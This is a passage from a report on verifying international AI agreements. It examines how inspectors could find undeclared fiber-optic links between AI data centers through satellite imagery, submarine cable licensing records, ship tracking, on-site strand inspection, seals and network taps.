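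Some pipeline operators now rely on satellites. *Gasunie and Orbital Eye* describes a six-month trial on close to 700 kilometers of Dutch gas pipeline in 2023. LSNed, which manages a pipeline corridor between Rotterdam and Antwerp, has since replaced its weekly helicopter patrols with satellite monitoring, according to Pipeline Technology Journal's *LSNed replaces weekly routine helicopter patrols with continuous satellite pipeline monitoring*. Fluid Handling's *Orbital Eye wins contract for satellite monitoring of pipeline networks* reports that an American operator has also made satellites its main method. These decisions suggest that satellites compare well with helicopter patrols, but that is not a demanding standard, because helicopters find about half of the known digs.

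Nearly all of this evidence also involves one company, Orbital Eye, which sells the monitoring service. Ridder was its managing director, and its employees helped write the Paris study and the study of short digs.

Unlike a pipeline operator, who must catch each dangerous dig before it causes damage, an inspector needs to notice a cable project only once, anywhere along its route. But the inspector must watch every route the cable might take, and a plow seam is fainter than the construction sites and roadworks that were common in the Paris trial.

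A direct test on fiber would be fairly easy to arrange. Verifiers could choose recently built cables with known routes and dates, mix them with corridors where nobody had laid cable, and ask analysts to tell them apart. The results would give a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

Buried lines sometimes remain detectable long after construction, but fiber is unlikely to. *Advanced Deep Learning Architectures for Accurate Detection of Subsurface Tile Drainage Pipes* (Breitkopf, Hackel and colleagues, 2022) describes image-analysis models trained to find drainage pipes under farmland. Those pipes drain the soil around them, which can change how the surface looks for as long as they work. A fiber conduit does not drain the soil, so its route is less likely to stay visible once the plants have grown back.

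### Searching a 50-kilometer corridor

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether anyone is laying cable between two declared sites 50 kilometers apart in an area of farmland and small towns. If the cable stays within 5 kilometers of the straight line between the sites, the search area is 500 square kilometers. The inspector can concentrate on the roads, railways and other rights-of-way that cables usually follow. If the area contains 300 kilometers of these and the inspector examines a 60-meter strip along each, the strips cover only 18 square kilometers.

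The inspector then has to photograph each part of the route before the ground recovers. Suppose the marks last four weeks and there is a 50% chance of clear sky on any attempt. With one attempt a week, the chance of at least one clear image is:

*1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%*

Cloudy weather often lasts for days, so the real chance is somewhat lower. A crew that plows 2,000 feet a day needs about 16 weeks for the route. Covering that period and the four weeks afterward would take 20 weekly sets of images, or 360 square kilometers of imagery for the strips alone. The full corridor would take 10,000 square kilometers. The actual purchase would fall in between, because satellites photograph areas much wider than 60 meters. An inspector who did not know when work might begin would have to keep buying images all year.

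Unrelated digging is a bigger problem than cloud. More than 60% of the activities in the Paris trial were groundworks, or about 39 in two months along 70 kilometers (0.28 per kilometer per month). The Dutch trial found about 0.17 active places per kilometer per month, excluding the pipeline extension. At those rates, 300 kilometers of strips would contain roughly 200 to 340 unrelated digs in four months. A search of the whole 500 square kilometers could find more than 5,000 at the Paris density.

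These estimates are rough. The Paris area probably has more construction than farmland does, but both trials missed some digs, and roadsides may attract more digging than the land above a gas pipeline.

The inspector could rule out most of the innocent digs by checking whether the digging advances from week to week. A crew plowing 2,000 feet a day covers about 3 kilometers in a working week, while most other digs stay in one place. If 270 innocent digs were scattered at random over the four months, any given 3-kilometer stretch would have about a one-in-seven chance of a new dig each week. Across the 300 kilometers, chance alone would then produce about one series of digs that moved to the next stretch every week for four weeks. There would be only about a 2 percent chance of a series lasting six weeks.

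The remaining series would mostly be real projects that follow a line, such as water mains, road repairs and household broadband. Permits and dig notices could explain some of them, but not finding a match would be weak evidence of a secret project. In the Dutch trial, only about a third of the detected places matched a registered dig, even without the pipeline extension.

### Cities, existing conduit and the purpose of a trench

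This search would work much less well in a city. A narrow cut in a road fills only about a tenth of a 0.3-meter pixel, trees and buildings hide parts of the street, and crews from many companies dig constantly. Taleb and colleagues found 50-centimeter images sufficient in rural and suburban areas but recommended 30-centimeter images among tall buildings. The surroundings of a new AI data center can be similarly hard to search, since the site may be full of trenches and machinery for years.

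Even a new rural route can have gaps in its visible trace, so an analyst who expects an unbroken line might dismiss a real route. Between Fort Rock, Oregon, and Reno, for example, Zayo planned to attach its conduit to 42 bridges and to cross 426 culverts, with boring as one of the methods.

Pulling cable through existing conduit is brief work, and the only visible signs may be a truck and a reel beside an open vault. Stringing cable on existing poles is just as brief. The cable is usually only a centimeter or two thick, too thin to stand out in an image with 0.3-meter resolution. Imagery also doesn't show upgrades made indoors.

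An image of a trench also shows very little about its purpose. A conduit for household broadband looks the same from above as one for an AI link, and once crews have refilled the trench, nobody can count the conduits or strands inside.

For reasons like these, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to its main verification methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) is more positive about using them to find data centers, which are much larger than trenches and give off heat. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check countries' reports about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. Fiber inspectors could similarly compare images with a link's declared route and construction dates, then visit places where the two disagree.

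Sentinel-2 has been collecting images since 2015, so an inspector who learns of a cable from a permit or an informant can also search its archive for the weeks when crews laid it. Sharper images of those weeks may not exist, because someone would usually have had to order them at the time.

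## Submarine cables and landing licenses

Undersea links are easier to discover than links on land because there are few cables, and each one needs a specialized ship, a landing site and usually a government's permission. TeleGeography, a research firm, counts 596 cable systems in service worldwide and another 112 announced. However, most public records describe whole cables and show little about who uses the fiber pairs inside them.

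Submarine cables contain far fewer fibers than land cables. Their seabed amplifiers get electricity from shore through the cable, which limits how many fiber pairs they can serve. MAREA, a cable from Virginia Beach to Bilbao, Spain, has eight pairs, while an 864-strand land cable has 432.

The MAREA cable can carry about 200 Tbit/s, or 25 Tbit/s per fiber pair. One pair could send the 16-terabit update for a one-trillion-parameter model in 0.64 seconds, and light takes another 0.03 seconds to cross the Atlantic. If a batch takes five seconds, the exchange would add about 13% to the training time, so a single pair could be a useful undeclared link.

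Today's submarine cables could not carry the largest AI links. Epoch AI's design needs 6 Pbit/s between neighboring sites, equal to the capacity of 30 MAREA cables. That is more than three times the world's international internet bandwidth, which TeleGeography put at 1,835 Tbit/s in 2025, according to the FCC's draft order *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026).

### From the survey to the data center

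A cable that lands in the United States typically leaves these records.

| Stage | Record | Who holds it | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route survey | Survey permits, maps of the seabed | Coastal states, cable owners | Partly |
| Landing license | Application, public notice, grant | FCC | Mostly |
| Coastal construction | Permits, environmental reviews | Army Corps of Engineers, state agencies | Usually |
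| Manufacture | Orders, factory tests | Cable maker, owners | No |
| Laying | Ship positions, warnings to other ships | Tracking services, maritime authorities | Yes |
| Finished cable | Exact route, nautical chart | Owners, chart makers | The chart only |
| Landing station | Equipment lists, access logs | Station operator, equipment owners | Rarely |
| Land segment | Road permits, fiber contracts | Road authorities, carriers | Partly |

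MAREA's license file became public well before the cable was finished. Subsidiaries of Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft and the Spanish carrier Telefónica, including Edge Cable Holdings USA, filed the *Joint Application for Cable Landing License* on May 25, 2016. The FCC's *Public Notice SCL00185S* listed the cable's endpoints and its length, 6,605 kilometers.

The FCC granted the license on May 2, 2017, more than 11 months after the application, according to its *Public Notice SCL00200* (2017). While the application was pending, Edge Cable Holdings USA (2017) and its partners asked to build and test the American part of the cable at their own risk. An inspector should therefore search pending applications as well as granted licenses.

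The companies also had to correct the file, which first stated that Microsoft would control the Virginia Beach landing station. Telxius, a Telefónica company, ended up managing the station day to day. An inspector who relied on the original application would have asked the wrong company for the station's access logs.

MAREA's traffic continues inland from the landing station to a data center in Richmond, according to Compute Law Blog's *How submarine cable landings and access work for AI data centers*. The land segment can be much longer. DC BLOX built a dark fiber route from its landing station in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, through Charleston, Augusta and Atlanta to Lithia Springs, Georgia, where Google has a large data center campus. An inspector has the same incomplete records for these land segments as for any other land fiber.

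### The American landing license

Since 1921, American law has required a license for any submarine cable that connects the United States to another country or connects two parts of the United States. Cables wholly within the continental United States are exempt. A license normally lasts 25 years.

The FCC's (2026) public notice for Le Vasa, a small cable, shows how much a license application can reveal. It describes a single segment from a landing station in Tafuna, American Samoa, to a named branching point on another cable, Bulikula. It also lists four fiber pairs, an expected initial capacity of 12 Tbit/s and a planned start of service in early 2027.

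The FCC also publishes a list, *Cable Landing Licenses Granted since 2016*, that gives each cable's applicant and endpoints. As with land permits, an inspector would need to know the names of the companies' subsidiaries. Google's Dunant cable to France is listed under GU Holdings, and Meta's cables are listed under Edge Cable Holdings.

A company must be on the landing license if it controls an American landing station, or if it owns at least 5% of the cable and uses the American end. One fiber pair in a 24-pair cable is about 4% of the cable, so a company that owned a single pair might not have to be on the license.

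Licenses can also lapse while their holders still need them. Law360's *FCC Fines Undersea Cable Cos. For Expired Landing Licenses* reported that four companies agreed to split a $45,000 fine for failing to renew on time.

### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

The FCC has recently begun to collect information on a cable's users as well as its owners. Its *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), the first major update to those rules since 2001, defined a submarine cable system to include the terminal equipment at its ends. This equipment includes the transceivers and can be in a data center far from the beach.

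The 2025 order also changed the annual capacity reports. According to the FCC's *Annual Circuit Capacity Reports* (2026), companies must now list every sale, lease or purchase of a fiber pair or part of its spectrum. For each one, they must name the cable, the landing points and whoever manages the fiber, if that is not the owner. They must also report their terminal equipment and include licensed cables between American points, which earlier reports left out.

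The FCC's submarine cable rules took effect on July 8, 2026, according to its *Office of International Affairs Announces Effective Date of Submarine Cable License Rules* (2026). The agency expects 133 companies to file reports. With these reports, an inspector could come much closer to a list of private links than with any regular American filing on land networks.

Companies can mark their reports to the FCC confidential by ticking a box. The FCC can share confidential data with the State Department and American security agencies, but foreign inspectors would need a separate right to see the data. The public totals also come late; the FCC released the figures for the end of 2024 in December 2025.

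Much of the reform concerns "foreign adversaries", a list that includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela's Maduro government. The FCC now presumes that it should refuse a license to any company in which one of these governments has control or a stake of at least 10%. The same presumption applies to companies based in those countries and to any new cable that would land in one. License holders also may not sign new leases that let such companies install or manage terminal equipment on an American cable.

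In June 2026, the FCC decided to require a license for anyone who owns or operates terminal equipment on a cable landing in the United States. Most companies receive the license automatically, without applying (Akin, *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime*, 2026). They must file annual capacity reports and have a security plan. Companies under foreign-adversary control cannot get the automatic license for new equipment.

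The agency wanted this power because, according to the draft order, companies under foreign-adversary control might otherwise operate on American cables "undetected for a considerable length of time, if detected at all". This is strong evidence that the older licenses did not reliably show who was using the fiber.

The new rules have not yet closed the gap. The FCC (2026) set them to take effect on September 25 but delayed many sections indefinitely. It also planned a one-time survey of terminal equipment owners, but had not conducted it by late August, when the trade association INCOMPAS (2026) commented on the rules.

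Cable owners can avoid a lengthy security review of a new application if they meet ten standards. One is to report their capacity leases and IRUs within 60 days of starting service and every year after that. These reports could be valuable to an AI inspector, but only for cables whose owners choose the faster process.

The FCC designed these reforms to find hostile foreign companies, so an undeclared link between two sites with the same American owner might raise no concern. An AI agreement would need its own rule for comparing the capacity reports with the list of declared sites.

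### Licensing in Australia and China

Australia's system is most informative about where cables are. Its communications regulator issues permits to install international cables in Australian waters. It has also declared protection zones off Sydney and Perth, where it restricts anchoring and some kinds of fishing. Ships' crews need to know the boundaries, so the zones are public.

The landing itself can be equally public. The cover photograph of *Connected & protected* (Brewster, Bashfield and colleagues, 2026) shows a ship bringing the Coral Sea Cable ashore at a Sydney beach in 2019.

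Since 1989, China has required the owner of a submarine cable to get one approval before surveying a route and another before laying the cable. The owner must also file the finished route with the marine authority, now the Ministry of Natural Resources. The industry ministry controls the gateways for international traffic, and state-owned carriers operate them, so a foreign company normally needs one of these carriers as a partner to land a cable.

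The Chinese government probably knows more than the American government about who uses its international cables, because so few companies control China's landing stations. But outsiders can see much less of the Chinese files than of the American ones, although the most useful American files, the capacity reports, can be confidential.

### Cable ships and public maps

Inspectors can check government records against the movements of cable ships. Recorded Future (2025), a security research company, counted about 80 ships worldwide that lay and repair sea cables. Five companies own more than half of them. Few companies build the cables. Alcatel, SubCom, NEC and HMN together delivered 53 systems between 2020 and 2024.

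Large ships on international voyages must broadcast their identity and position, and commercial services record these signals. Cable ships typically lay 100 to 200 kilometers a day in deep water, so a cable as long as MAREA would take one to two months to lay. A cable ship that moves slowly from one coast to another is probably laying a new cable. A repair ship usually works around one spot, where its crew lifts both ends of the damaged cable and splices in a new piece.

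Journalists have used these signals to help expose a secret military cable. In February 2022, the cable ship CS Dependable arrived off Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with an American naval base. Over the next month, its crew laid a cable to the base. *Inside the Subsea Cable Firm Secretly Helping America Take On China* (Brock, 2023), a Reuters report, based this account on ship tracking data, satellite images and information from four people who knew about the operation.

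The cable was a spur from a commercial line between Australia and Oman, according to Data Center Dynamics. Public records of the main line would not have been enough to find the spur. The case is encouraging for inspectors, but the report came out almost 17 months after the ship arrived, and the journalists had help from insiders. The case also doesn't show how many secret cables remain undiscovered.

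Ship tracking is less reliable for short coastal routes, where a barge or small vessel can lay the cable in shallow water. Military vessels don't have to broadcast their positions, and other ships' signals sometimes go missing. An inspector who finds a gap in a cable ship's track should check satellite images rather than treat the gap as proof of a secret cable.

Public cable maps list cables, owners and landing points, but often simplify the routes. Nautical charts are better for finding a cable's position near shore, because ships' crews need to know where not to anchor. Pearls and Irritations' *US military pays $300M to divert Australian communication cable through Diego-Garcia* used charts to show that a British intelligence site in Oman is at one of the country's few cable landings. Neither the maps nor the charts show who uses each fiber pair.

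### Fiber pairs and capacity inside a cable

A major user of a submarine cable can be missing from the list of owners in its license. Amazon was not an applicant for MAREA's license, but Converge Digest reported that Amazon's cloud division would lease one of the cable's eight fiber pairs. Such a lease gives another company control of about 25 Tbit/s without changing the cable's ownership.

Several users can also share a single fiber pair. The pair's owner can divide its spectrum into "virtual fiber pairs", and each customer can attach its own terminal equipment and resell part of its share. The owner of two AI sites could therefore connect them using a few wavelengths rented from a company that itself rents from the cable's owner. The new American capacity reports should expose more of these arrangements if every company in the chain has to file and does so accurately.

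Meta's planned Aurora cable, from New Jersey to Denmark, will probably have several fiber owners too. According to SubTel Forum, the application describes 24 fiber pairs with a total design capacity of about 497 Tbit/s. It lets each fiber owner manage its own terminal equipment and mentions that dark fiber could be resold, but it does not state how much capacity will be lit when service begins.

The companies most likely to own AI sites on both sides of an ocean are also the main users of submarine cables. Compute Law Blog, citing The Register, reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon use about 71% of international subsea capacity, up from 10% a decade ago. Most of this capacity presumably serves ordinary cloud and internet traffic. But a company that already has several fiber pairs could assign one to AI training without buying anything, so even a perfect record of sales would not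 show the change.

Replacing terminal equipment on shore can also raise a cable's capacity without a ship or a new landing. MAREA's initial design capacity was 160 Tbit/s, and the current figure is 200 Tbit/s. Its open design lets users install newer equipment as it becomes available.

Submarine cables have less room for such upgrades than cables on land, because their owners can't easily add fibers or change the amplifiers on the seabed. MAREA's 25 Tbit/s per fiber pair and Aurora's 20.7 Tbit/s are less than half of what Meta gets from a pair on land. An inspector who knows a submarine cable's design can therefore set a fairly tight upper limit on its capacity, even without access to the terminal equipment.

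### Domestic and military cables

A cable within one country's waters may leave no record abroad. In the United States, a domestic cable, such as one between two points in California, needs a landing license only if it goes more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. A cable that stays within that limit would still normally need construction permits, so an inspector should search the Army Corps of Engineers' files as well as the FCC's.

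Coastal cables deserve attention because they can connect sites close enough for efficient joint training. They are also harder to find than ocean crossings, since laying them takes less time and may not need a large ship.

Public descriptions of commercial cables can omit military branches. Reuters reported in November 2025 that a new cable between Australia's east and west coasts would have a branch to the naval base HMAS Stirling. The project's public materials mentioned only a landing in Perth, 60 kilometers to the north. Governments have legitimate reasons to hide such branches, so an AI agreement would need a way to confirm, without revealing what the branches carry, that they do not connect AI sites.

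### Records in two countries

When a cable connects two countries, each government usually has its own records of it. For MAREA, inspectors could compare American and Spanish records of the owners, the number of fiber pairs, the landing dates and the equipment at each end. If the American records listed seven pairs in use but equipment in Spain showed light on all eight, inspectors would know to investigate the unlisted pair.

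Matching files are weaker evidence if both came from the same company, because the company could have left the same user out of each. Allied governments might also agree to hide a link. Inspectors should therefore compare the files with physical checks at both landing stations.

A government can control all the records of a domestic link on land, but not those at the foreign end of a sea cable. The government at that end can order the landing station's operator to identify the user of each fiber pair, and can trace the land segment from the station to the data center.

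## Inspecting where fiber enters a data center

Every fiber link to a declared site has to cross the site's boundary, so the data center is the strongest place to check for undeclared links, as long as inspectors can get in and find every cable entry. This applies whether the owner laid new fiber or leased existing fiber from a carrier.

An agreement would have to define the data center's boundary. If it ran around each building on a campus, inspectors would also have to account for all the cables between buildings. A boundary around the whole campus would exclude those cables, but a cable could pass under the fence anywhere along several kilometers. Inspectors would probably look for cables along the fence and count strands indoors, where they connect to equipment.

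### From the wall to the equipment

Before a visit, the operator would provide drawings of every conduit, vault and cable entry, along with a list of its declared circuits. Inspectors would walk around the building and through its basement, looking for entries that the drawings omit. A large data center usually has at least two entrance rooms, on different sides of the building, so that a single digging accident cannot disconnect it. Inspectors could also seal the ends of empty conduits, because a crew could pull cable through them later.

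Inspectors next count the strands in each cable. Manufacturers usually print the strand count on the cable's jacket. If the printed count is 864 and the operator's list includes 576, the inspectors need to find the other 288. Those strands may be coiled in a tray with nothing attached.

Inspectors would then follow the strands indoors. In or near the entrance room, technicians join the outdoor cable to an indoor one that ends at a patch panel, a board of numbered sockets. Short cables connect these sockets to equipment or, in a meet-me room, to another company's panel. For each socket in use, the inspectors would note which port it leads to and look for a matching declared circuit.

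Inspectors would count the fiber strands in use and compare the total with the operator's records, much as nuclear inspectors do with fuel rods, as Nuclear Engineering International describes. A strand count can go out of date faster than a fuel rod count, because a technician can put a spare strand into use in minutes. Fiber inspectors would therefore also seal the unused strands, photograph the seals and return unannounced to check them.

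### What the instruments show

An optical power meter measures how much light comes out of a strand, but a technician normally has to unplug the strand to use it, which interrupts any traffic. The clip-on detector that carriers' technicians use avoids this by bending the fiber and sensing the light that leaks out, but some newer fiber leaks so little that the detector may miss it. One strand of each pair carries light out of the building, so inspectors have to measure that one on the equipment side of the panel.

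A time-domain reflectometer sends a short pulse of light into a strand and records the echoes. The glass scatters a little light back along its whole length, and connectors and breaks often reflect more. The instrument calculates how far away each echo comes from:

*distance = speed of light in glass × time until the echo returns ÷ 2*

Light travels through the fiber at 200,000 kilometers per second, so an echo that returns after 500 microseconds comes from 50 kilometers away. That distance is the length of the glass, which is longer than the route on a map because crews leave spare coils of cable along the way.

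A reflectometer does not identify the place where a strand ends. If inspectors suspect that a dark strand joins two declared sites, one team can shine a light into it at the first site while another looks for that light at the second. This test is close to conclusive for sites up to about 100 kilometers apart. On longer routes, a reflectometer usually cannot read past the first amplifier hut, because an ordinary amplifier blocks the echoes.

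| Tool | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter or clip-on detector | Whether a strand has light in it now | Earlier or later use, capacity, destination |
| Reflectometer | Length of a strand, position of splices and breaks | Anything beyond an amplifier or other active equipment |
| Light source at one site, meter at the other | An unbroken strand joins the two sites | Links that pass through active equipment on the way |
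| Seal | Whether someone has opened a panel since the last visit | Work elsewhere, a skillfully replaced seal |
| Camera | Who worked on a panel, and when | Rooms without cameras, changes made by software |
| Router inventory and logs | Installed transceivers, times when a link was working | Equipment the router does not control, edited logs |

The seals and cameras would also need protection. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes seals as a useful extra layer but expresses doubt that anyone will soon make equipment fully tamper-evident against a highly capable government. It therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards constantly watch the equipment.

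The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs monitoring on this scale. It collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors worldwide, according to the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras in AI data centers, mainly to watch the chips. Cameras meant to reveal new links would have to point at the cable entries and patch panels instead.

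### Dark strands and innocent first stops

A strand that is dark during an inspection may have been in use that morning, because an operator can switch off a transceiver with a command before inspectors reach the meet-me room. A dark reading is therefore weak evidence that the strand has gone unused, unless a seal has prevented its use since the last visit.

Inspectors can still learn something from a dark strand. It may be plugged into a transceiver, and the router's log may show that the port was working the week before. The reflectometer also measures the strand's length. If a supposedly spare strand is 83 kilometers long and another declared site is about that far away by cable, a second team should go there and look for the other end.

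A more serious problem is that many strands go only as far as a carrier's exchange building, perhaps a few kilometers away, where the carrier's equipment forwards the data. A link to another AI site can start this way and look like hundreds of ordinary circuits. Inspectors at the data center can work out how much capacity runs to the exchange building, but to learn where the data goes next, they need the carrier's circuit list or access to that building.

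### Checking a building against its drawings

The IAEA has decades of experience comparing buildings to their drawings, which it calls design information verification. A country describes each nuclear facility in a questionnaire, and inspectors check that the operator built it as described and has not changed it without notice. *Design Information Verification for Nuclear Safeguards* (Bean, Metcalf and Durst, 2009) lists what inspectors look for, including undeclared space in basements and pipe trenches, connections between areas, and every entry and exit for nuclear material.

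The work is mostly manual. Inspectors bring tape measures, laser distance meters, plant drawings, and photographs and sketches from earlier visits. They normally repeat the check once a year and may return when the operator modifies the plant.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes the same kind of check for AI data centers, in which inspectors would look for hidden rooms. The checks of trenches and entries would be the most useful for fiber.

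Some of the IAEA's newer tools would help. *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* (Jung, Lebrun and colleagues) describes a laser scanner that makes a three-dimensional model of a room in a few minutes, accurate to the millimeter. Software compares the model with one from an earlier visit and highlights any changes. This would reveal a new conduit along a wall, but not one inside it.

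Ground-penetrating radar can find buried objects without digging. It reaches up to 15 meters in dry sand or rock, but sometimes less than 1 meter in wet ground or clay. Zayo's conduit between Prineville and Reno is about 0.9 meters deep, and Meta's trench in New Albany is up to 6 meters deep. Radar could probably find both in dry sand but might miss both in wet clay. A clear radar image of a conduit also doesn't show whether it contains fiber.

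Fiber is also harder to find than some of the things nuclear inspectors look for. Radiation can reveal a hidden pipe full of nuclear material, and researchers have built cameras that show where the radiation comes from. A glass strand behind a wall emits nothing comparable. Inspectors of AI data centers would therefore benefit even more than nuclear inspectors from visiting during construction, while trenches and walls are still open, and keeping photographs of what they see. For data centers that already exist, they may have only the operator's drawings.

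A shortage of trained staff could delay the start of such inspections. Bean and colleagues reported in 2009 that the IAEA had three of the laser scanners and that perhaps 30 of its roughly 250 inspectors knew how to use them. But the number of visits should be manageable, since visiting each of 50 declared AI sites four times a year would take 200 visits. Hiroshima for Peace reports that the IAEA carried out 676 design verifications and 2,262 inspections in one reporting period around 2022.

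### Monitoring traffic between visits

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as something governments could use today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without disrupting it, could fill the gaps between visits.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) estimated the cost of tapping all traffic between an AI data center and the outside world. In Cankaya's estimate, a group of 256 GPUs answering users' questions would send out about 385,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second, or 0.77 gigabits per second including the formatting around each token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs would need about 600 gigabits per second.

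To allow for other traffic, Cankaya multiplied this by 100, to 60 terabits per second. Tapping that much traffic would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. That is just under 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, a data center of that size built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

This estimate fits a site that mainly serves users, but sites that train models together exchange far more data. Meta's smallest connection between two regions carries 16 petabits per second, about 267 times the capacity that Cankaya assumed. At the same cost per terabit, the parts to tap it would cost about $236 million. That is 2.5% of the cost of Colossus 1, which is affordable for a site that expensive but no longer negligible.

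The estimate also leaves out the physical security needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the taps, so inspectors would still have to find every cable first. The taps can then measure how much data each cable carries between inspectors' visits.

Because neither side would want to trust the other's equipment, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes using optical splitters, pieces of fused glass that send part of the light down a second strand. They contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them. The inspectors' device sends only digital fingerprints of the traffic to the inspectorate, and a splitter on that outgoing line lets the operator see everything the inspectors receive.

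The inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and ask the operator to produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one:

*1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ = 96%*

The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic the site has.

An inspector who only wants to know whether two sites are training a model together could use a simpler method and measure only the volume of traffic between them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two small servers. In one comparison, training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second, while answering users averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. A low-communication training method cut total training traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes.

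The experiment used two servers with four GPUs in total. Data centers are much larger, and they also send each other backups and copies of finished models. Just loading a model briefly exceeded the proposed limit in the experiment. Like the taps, the method works only if the monitoring covers every link.

Nobody has yet shown that such monitoring would withstand a determined government. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one group will build verification equipment and another will try to defeat it. One of the project's goals is to detect network traffic above an approved limit.

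### Challenge inspections

Routine visits cover only the places an agreement lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member country that suspects a violation at a facility in another member country request a challenge inspection there, even if the facility was not declared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains.

A similar right would help with the exchange building problem. If strands from a declared site end at a carrier's building, inspectors could use a challenge inspection to follow them inside, even though the building is undeclared and has no AI chips. Inspectors could also ask to enter an amplifier hut or a building next to the campus.

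The chemical weapons procedure would be too slow to catch a link in use. The host country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive, and can take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside the site's perimeter. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *CWC Treaty Verification* lists securing the site and monitoring its exits among the steps taken while the inspectors wait. Exit monitoring makes sense for chemicals, which someone would have to drive away, but an operator can switch off a fiber link without removing anything from the site. A set of 64 transceivers also fits in a small box.

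The cables are harder to remove. Five days after the request, inspectors could still find a strand that connects two sites, along with its splices and perhaps gaps in the router's logs. An agreement on fiber should also set a much shorter deadline for access to panels and entrance rooms. Without one, inspectors should use a challenge inspection to look for connections, and rely on taps or carrier records to show whether those connections were used.

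Governments may also hesitate to use the right to request a challenge inspection. No country requested one in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, partly because making an accusation is politically damaging, and embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. Frequent routine visits, which require no accusation, would probably find more links.

### Secrets and sabotage

Operators have two main reasons to resist inspections. Inspectors might learn trade secrets, and they could use their access to the cables to damage them or prepare an attack. In a survey cited by American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), 61% of professionals called physical security a leading threat to American data centers, up from 40% in 2024.

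Such worries have weakened agreements before. In the 1990s, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That paper recommends limiting data center inspections to the largest clusters. The chemical industry faced similar risks, but OTA, a research office of the US Congress, concluded in 1993 that companies could reduce them by preparing for inspections.

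Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules, the host country may cover equipment, clear screens, put away documents and ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hides does not violate the treaty. IAI, an Italian research institute, warned that principles like "need to know" would probably fail without specific procedures.

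Fiber inspections suit managed access well because inspectors need to see only the cable entries, the panels and the ports where cables end, not the chips, the models or the data. The operator can cover everything else. A power meter measures the strength of the light without reading the data it carries. Labels in a shared meet-me room could expose other companies' customers, so the operator could replace the names with code numbers and keep the key for disputed cases.

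To reduce the risk of sabotage, the operator's technicians could handle the cables while inspectors watch and read the instruments. The operator could examine those instruments beforehand. Inspectors can test many working strands without interrupting them by using a wavelength that the traffic does not use. The working draft on low-trust verification also suggests teams of inspectors from different backgrounds, who would monitor each other.

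The finished records would be sensitive too, since a map of every cable entry would help a saboteur. They would be safest in a locked cabinet at the site. But Bean and colleagues found that nuclear inspectors often struggle because their reference materials are locked away from the place they are inspecting. An agreement would need to guarantee that inspectors can open the cabinet as soon as they arrive, with the operator present.

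### A campus with 20,736 strands

Suppose a campus has 12 cable entries, each with two cables of 864 strands, or 20,736 strands in total. The strands end at 72 panels with 288 sockets each. The operator has declared 2,000 strands as lit, all of them on eight panels. Of these, 1,800 go to other declared sites and 200 go to a carrier's exchange building.

If checking a strand for light takes one minute, the first inspection requires about 346 hours of work. Six teams working eight hours a day would finish in a little over seven days. The teams would also want to know where the 18,736 dark strands lead. Cables of this size often group their strands in ribbons of 12, with all the strands in a ribbon following the same path, so the teams could start with one reflectometer test per ribbon. At two minutes per test, this would take about one more day. Testing one strand per ribbon could miss a strand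 that a technician had spliced separately from the rest.

Inspecting a random sample of 1,000 strands would save time, but the sample would have only a 45% chance of including any of the 12 strands in a link like WhiteFibre's, and about a 9% chance for a link with a single pair.

Seals save much more time. After the first inspection, the teams could seal the 64 panels that have only dark strands. On the next visit, they would need less than a day to check the 64 seals and test the 2,304 strands on the other eight panels. This works only if the operator keeps its lit strands on a few panels, so an agreement should require that where possible.

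Some strands will not match the records. If the operator's list is wrong for 1% of the lit strands, inspectors will have 20 cases to investigate, most of them probably due to wrong labels or outdated records. The working draft warns that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treat every technical error as cheating, but that accepting every excuse makes cheating easier. It recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. For fiber, the operator might have a day to explain a mismatch, after which inspectors could trace the strand to its far end.

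The remaining 200 strands go to the exchange building. They make 100 pairs, which could carry about 5 petabits per second with Meta's equipment. This is about 85 times the traffic that Cankaya allowed for a site with 200,000 GPUs, so inspectors would have good reason to ask what the capacity is for. The operator might have an ordinary explanation, such as backups or spare capacity for a cloud business. But one pair would be enough to train a trillion-parameter model with another site, and inspectors could not rule that out without following all 100 pairs through the exchange building.

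## What telecom operators would have to declare

A carrier usually knows where the fiber strands from an AI site lead, but one of the most detailed drafts of an international AI agreement does not require carriers to report this. The draft places duties on governments and the owners of AI chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published it in 2025 and amended it in April 2026.

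### The draft definition of a cluster

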